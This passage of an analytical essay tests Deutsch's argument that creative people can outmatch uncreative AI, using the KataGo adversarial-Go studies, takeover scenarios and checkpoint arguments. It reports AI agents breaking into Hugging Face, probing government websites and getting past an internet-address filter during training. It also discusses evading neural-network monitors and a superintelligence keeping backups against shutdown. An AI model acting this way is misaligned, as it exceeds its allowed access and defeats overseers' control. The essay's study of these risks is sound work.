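| | Process reading | Novelty reading | Competence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | No protection | Runaway improvement without people is unlikely; fast improvement with people remains possible | AI gets stuck whenever it meets a problem that people have not prepared it for |
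| Takeover with unknown technology | No protection | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Takeover by known means | No protection | Little protection; coordination and access matter more | Strong protection, because people can resist in ways that nobody prepared the AI for |
| Gradual disempowerment | No protection | Some people keep economic leverage; political control is still at risk | Slower, because employers and governments need people for unusual cases |

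The process reading again rules out none of the scenarios. The limits described in the competence column would protect people the most, but they may not last, given how quickly AI has improved on unfamiliar problems. Even while they last, they protect people less against gradual disempowerment than against the other scenarios, since an army or a tax office might keep a few experts for unusual cases and still not need most people's cooperation.

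On the novelty reading, critical rationalists have a good case against runaway self-improvement and takeover with unknown technology, the two scenarios that depend most on discovery. Their case against Karnofsky's version has to rest instead on the billions of people his AI systems would face. Those people can think of things that no AI has read about, but they would have to do so in time.

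## Whether creative people can outmatch uncreative systems

Deutsch's best argument for premise 4 comes from prehistory. In his 2019 essay, he asks why people with modern brains made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He answers that their cultures trained every child to copy the elders and to dread anything new. By adulthood, he writes, people had "in effect been reduced to AIs", highly skilled at preserving their culture but unable to solve unexpected problems. He concludes that the more people's creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse they cope with unforeseen difficulties.

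His argument is about persons, but it extends naturally to machines. If confinement to one channel impairs a creative mind, a system that never had creativity should do even worse. People only have to find a situation its methods don't cover, even if they can't beat it at what it does well. This defence of the safety inference is stronger than most because it doesn't assume that AI is weak.

However, the same prehistory contains a counterexample. On Deutsch's account, the evolution of memes (ideas that people pass on by imitation) held progress back because it favours whatever people copy most faithfully. Nobody designed that process, and it had no understanding of its own. He calls the children it acted on "paragons of critical thought", yet it suppressed their innovation in every generation for thousands of centuries. Deutsch adds that only human action can suppress innovation this way,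 so the process worked through people, and he thinks that we have known better since the Enlightenment. But if his history is right, a process without creativity outmatched universal explainers for most of the time they have existed.

Prehistory left few records, so both uses of it are speculative. Games provide better evidence, because researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

### The amateur and the Go program

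In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". Six years after the match, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, a program even stronger than AlphaGo, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

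Pelrine had learned the method from an experiment he helped run. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could get that copy's move for any position, but it had no access to KataGo's weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented these passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

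They trained another adversary against the repaired version, with about 14 percent of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The new adversary used a different strategy, getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detected the problem only one move before it lost the ring. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

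The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. Pelrine learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it himself without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

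This is what Deutsch's argument predicts. A program far better at Go than any human had a weakness that people could understand, teach to each other and exploit whenever they liked.

But an optimizer found both weaknesses by trial and error, and people understood them only afterwards. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited either weakness.

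A critical rationalist can answer, as Deutsch did about the arbitrage machine, that the valuable thing was the researchers' idea of how to search. This answer has some merit, because the project was inspired by a board position that one of the researchers, Michael Dennis, had constructed and that confused KataGo. But once somebody has had the idea, the search itself requires no creativity, and it is equally available to people who want to find weaknesses in somebody else's defences.

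### Repairs that did not hold

The argument that creative people can outmatch uncreative systems would be much weaker if programmers could fix a system's weakness as soon as they heard about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing Go programs and defeated all three.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from December 2022 he started a small share of those practice games from positions with dangerous rings in them. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained new ones, including one that beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at a moderate search setting, after training with only 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo. It used a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The developer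 added examples of this attack to KataGo's training. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. This adversary used rings again, but larger and more oblong ones.

The second repair was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the retrained KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a new adversary outside the arms race. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the training had given KataGo some protection.

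The third repair replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays as well as top humans when it searches deeply, but it lost 78 percent of its games against an adversary adapted to it.

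A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post on the forum LessWrong about this research, suggests that a program playing itself rarely encounters rings, so it never gets enough examples to learn how they work. People don't need many examples. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find the differences between the rings subtle and handle them all about equally easily, while the program can master one kind and fail at the next.

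This example illustrates the critical rationalists' argument well. Someone who understands why a surrounded group in Go dies can apply the explanation to a ring of any shape. The program seems to have many skills that work in the situations it has practised, and gaps where it hasn't practised enough.

The gaps may not be permanent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and they think training a Go program on enough different attacks may protect it fully. They tested nothing later than May 2024. Some newer evidence also suggests that people can do better against KataGo without any trick. In 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one with a handicap of only two stones, apparently just by playing very well. But he needed the handicap, so playing well would not have been enough on its own.

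### Who is attacking whom

In these experiments, people and their adversarial programs attacked and KataGo defended. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go seems to favour attackers. But in most of the threat models that worry people, the AI system or its user attacks and everyone else defends.

Many of the defences are themselves neural networks, including models that watch other agents for dangerous actions and many spam filters and fraud detectors. An attacker who can test one of these repeatedly can search for inputs it misjudges, much as the adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, without needing to understand why they work. The KataGo attack is the best evidence that people can outmatch an uncreative system, but it is also evidence that an uncreative system can get past the defences people rely on.

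Wang and colleagues also knew which system they were playing and had a copy of it to practise on, advantages that defenders usually lack. Popperians hold that thinking starts with a problem, and people who don't know they are under attack don't yet have one. OpenAI, for example, did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A creative person who is missing the relevant fact can also be as confident as KataGo was just before it lost the ring.

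The adversary could also lose games without doing any harm. A new adversary starts by playing at random and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against older, weaker versions. Conjecture and criticism work similarly, since people learn by making mistakes they survive. But people can't safely learn this way from some harms. If a pathogen has killed a tenth of the population, even an excellent explanation of what went wrong will help only the survivors.

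People get some practice on weaker AI, because less capable systems cause smaller incidents first. This is a good reason for optimism, and it fits Deutsch's view that problems lead to knowledge. But the practice may not carry over to more capable systems. In the Go experiment, a method that beat an early version of KataGo did not work well on later versions, and each version seemed to have its own weaknesses.

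The number of copies also matters, and it helps both sides. If a million copies of a model share a flaw, people who discover it can use it against all of them. Pelrine's trick spread this way from one program to another. But the frozen KataGo couldn't change its play between games. If copies can pass on a record of what defeated one of them, or if whoever runs them can retrain them, a trick will work only until the others have adjusted. People would then have to keep finding new tricks. The creativity claim gives some reason to think they could, but it doesn't guarantee that they could do so quickly enough.

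### Thirty days or sixty

KataGo always waits for its opponent to move, but most dangers do not. Suppose a harm doubles every three days, as a computer worm or an epidemic might do early on, and defenders need some number of days to stop it. By then it has grown by

growth = 2^(days ÷ 3)

With invented numbers, defenders who need 30 days allow ten doublings, so the harm grows 1,024-fold. Defenders who need 60 days allow twenty, and it grows 1,048,576-fold. If it began with 100 infected computers, there are about 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second. The slower defenders took only twice as long but face a problem a thousand times as large. (Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets, but by then much of the damage has happened.)

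Both groups of defenders may be equally creative. Suppose the 60 days consist of 20 to notice the problem, 10 to explain it and 30 to produce and distribute a remedy. If the defenders were creative enough to find the explanation at once, they would finish in 50 days, and the harm would grow about 100,000-fold, a tenth of its growth over 60 days. If they instead took the usual 10 days to explain the problem but halved the time for everything else, they would finish in 35 days, and the harm would grow only about 3,000-fold.

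Creativity can shorten the other stages too, because people can invent better detectors and faster ways to make vaccines. But they have to do most of this before they know exactly what they will face, as the designers of the Flash Crash safeguard did. Deutsch could say that a creative society does exactly this, and he would be right about a society that actually prepares. The outcome therefore depends on response time as well as on who is creative, and we can't infer response time from an argument about the nature of minds.

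### The $60,000 bomb

The economist Tyler Cowen told Patel, on his podcast, that he expected humanity to last only about 700 more years. Patel offered what he took to be Deutsch's answer, that creative, optimistic societies invent ways to protect themselves faster than static, totalitarian ones invent ways to destroy. Cowen replied that this might be true, but that destroying things costs much less than building them. He asked what will happen when a new bomb costs $60,000, or when someone makes the kind of mistake that nearly led to disaster in the Cold War.

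Patel put this objection to Deutsch, who answered that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilization. Plagues used to kill a third or a half of the population in some places, and nothing prevented them from killing 99 percent. At any time in the past two million years, a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out humanity, but now, he said, "it will just mean higher taxation." He thought that even if people deliberately used every available weapon, some would survive and resolve never to do it again.

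He said that people can make so many wrong choices that they destroy themselves, and that denying this would contradict the universality of the human mind. But he saw no reason why people who keep solving problems should suddenly stop.

The record he describes is impressive, and pessimists often ignore it. But most of the dangers in it came from nature, and diseases and asteroids do not get cheaper to use every year, as AI does. The asteroid example also depends on plenty of warning, because a ten-kilometre asteroid has roughly 250,000 times the volume of the one whose orbit NASA changed in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

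Deutsch's reply about weapons concerns the end of civilization, and he says such a war would cause "a vast amount of suffering", which is a catastrophe by the standard of the safety inference. Cowen's cheap bomb could therefore cause a catastrophe even if Deutsch is right that some people would survive and rebuild.

Deutsch's claim about the speed of invention also doesn't answer most of Cowen's point about cost. Suppose a $60,000 bomb could hit any of 10,000 buildings, and that someone has invented a barrier that protects one building for $60,000. Even if the defenders have the barrier in time, they must spend $600 million to guard every building against one bomb. Some defensive knowledge avoids this problem because it protects everyone at once. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, and arresting the bomber protects all 10,000 buildings. Cowen's objection therefore applies mainly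 where defenders have to protect each target separately.

The attacker may also live in an open society, and he can buy, steal or download what open societies have invented, including AI models. Faster invention in an open society may therefore make both attackers and defenders more capable.

Deutsch also addressed Bostrom's metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, but a black ball stands for a technology that destroys whoever invents it. If people keep drawing, it seems they must eventually draw a black one. Deutsch replied that each white ball reduces the number of black balls in the urn, because new knowledge can make a once-fatal technology survivable.

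A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose people draw one ball a year, and the chance of a black ball stays at 1 percent. Their chance of surviving Cowen's 700 years is

0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. Now suppose each white ball reduces the following year's risk by 1 percent of its current value, so the risk is 1 percent in the first year, 0.99 percent in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving 700 years rises to about 37 percent, and it hardly falls after that, because the remaining risk is so small.

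Deutsch distrusts calculations of this kind, but this one supports his reply to Bostrom. Even if every year carries some danger, disaster isn't certain as long as the danger shrinks fast enough. Cowen would reply that cheaper destruction puts black balls back into the urn. Deutsch admitted that the next ball could be black, although he said every argument that it will be black is fallacious. Neither he nor Cowen can settle from general principles whether defensive knowledge will grow fast enough.

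### Opportunities to stop

Many people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity argue that people will have many chances to step in before any disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this argument from the media and combines them into one, called Checkpoints for Intervention.

Its first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. The second is that these checkpoints include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the system access to weapons of mass destruction, and then failing to switch it off. The third is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they meet. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

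Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice what the computers were doing and turn them off. He has since called AI an existential threat, mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, greatly outperforms people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. It could earn money by trading, break into military networks, and keep backup copies in case somebody tried to shut it down.

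Someone who accepts the creativity claim can reject part of this objection, because a system that can't create explanations doesn't outperform people at everything. That makes the later checkpoints more useful than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. But a system can make backups and exploit software flaws without a new theory, so the checkpoints' value would depend on how well people have secured the computers.

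Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, whether to build the system at all, more promising. They raise two difficulties that don't depend on superintelligence. People might not recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, since new abilities can appear without warning and developers understand little about how their models work inside. Even if some do, they have to persuade their competitors to stop as well. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI experiments in 2023, no leading company took part.

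The argument also has a logical gap, because people can have an opportunity without being able to use it. In asking the question, Schmidt also assumes that people will notice in time. Gradual disempowerment may never reach an obvious checkpoint, because each step looks like an ordinary business decision.

Adding more checkpoints may also help less than people expect. If there were five, each with an independent 80 percent chance that people would intervene, people would miss all five only once in 3,125 cases (0.2^5 = 0.00032). But if every failure had the same cause, such as fear of losing to a competitor, they might miss all five about one time in five. The real figure presumably lies between these, and competition makes the higher one more plausible. Still, the argument is right that people make these decisions, and incentives to allow an unfavourable outcome don't make it inevitable.

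### Which knowledge comes first

Patel asked Deutsch whether it might be reasonable to stop some gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens to learn how they could become more dangerous. Deutsch usually favors continuing research, but his answer was surprisingly accommodating.

Deutsch first said he wouldn't want to stop research just because it might discover something new. But he thought it could be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure before doing the risky experiments, and he regarded this as part of the same research. For example, he said, someone who plans to pump reagents through plastic hoses might first find out how to make the hoses less permeable. All research involves deciding which knowledge to seek first.

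Patel then asked whether the experiments could be forbidden until laboratories met a certain standard. Deutsch replied, "Yes, in principle, that will be reasonable." He said he didn't know enough about the laboratories to judge the actual case, but he was very suspicious of making all of them stop and meet one criterion. He suspected that stopping would be unnecessary and the criterion inappropriate. He thought the right criterion depends on the research.

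For AI, the same ordering would mean learning how to contain an agent before training a more capable one that might escape. As with the hose, the reason for containment is what might get out, so no one has to believe that the agent is a person or that it is creative. Deutsch's point about scheduling doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so it would still apply if he objected that AI is less dangerous than a modified virus.

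Two AI companies did something like this in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

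These pauses resemble the schedule Deutsch found reasonable more than the blanket stop he distrusted. Each company stopped particular kinds of work because of particular failures, and meant to continue once it had better safeguards. Nobody imposed a single standard on the whole industry. But both companies got the order partly wrong, because they did much of the safety work only after their models had broken into real organisations.

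OpenAI's repairs also failed to prevent the next problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

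A critical rationalist could fairly describe this as error correction. The company found a mistake, stopped, tried a remedy, found another mistake and stopped again, all before anything terrible had happened. That was much better than carrying on, but it also resembles the repairs to KataGo, where defending against one attack gave little protection against the next. OpenAI could learn this way without serious harm because the failures were small. The approach would be much riskier with a system whose first serious failure couldn't be undone.

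Deutsch's worry about unsuitable criteria applies to the September pause too. A pause that includes evaluation can delay some of the experiments that would show whether the new safeguards work. A narrower pause might let researchers test a model in an environment sealed off from the internet, although the July attack began in an environment that OpenAI had believed was sealed.

The companies also decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough. Their competitors did not have to stop and could use every week of delay to catch up. Anthropic had already loosened its commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pauses partly answer Swoboda and colleagues' objection, because they show that companies will sometimes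 stop without being forced to. They provide much less evidence that a company would stay stopped while a rival was overtaking it.
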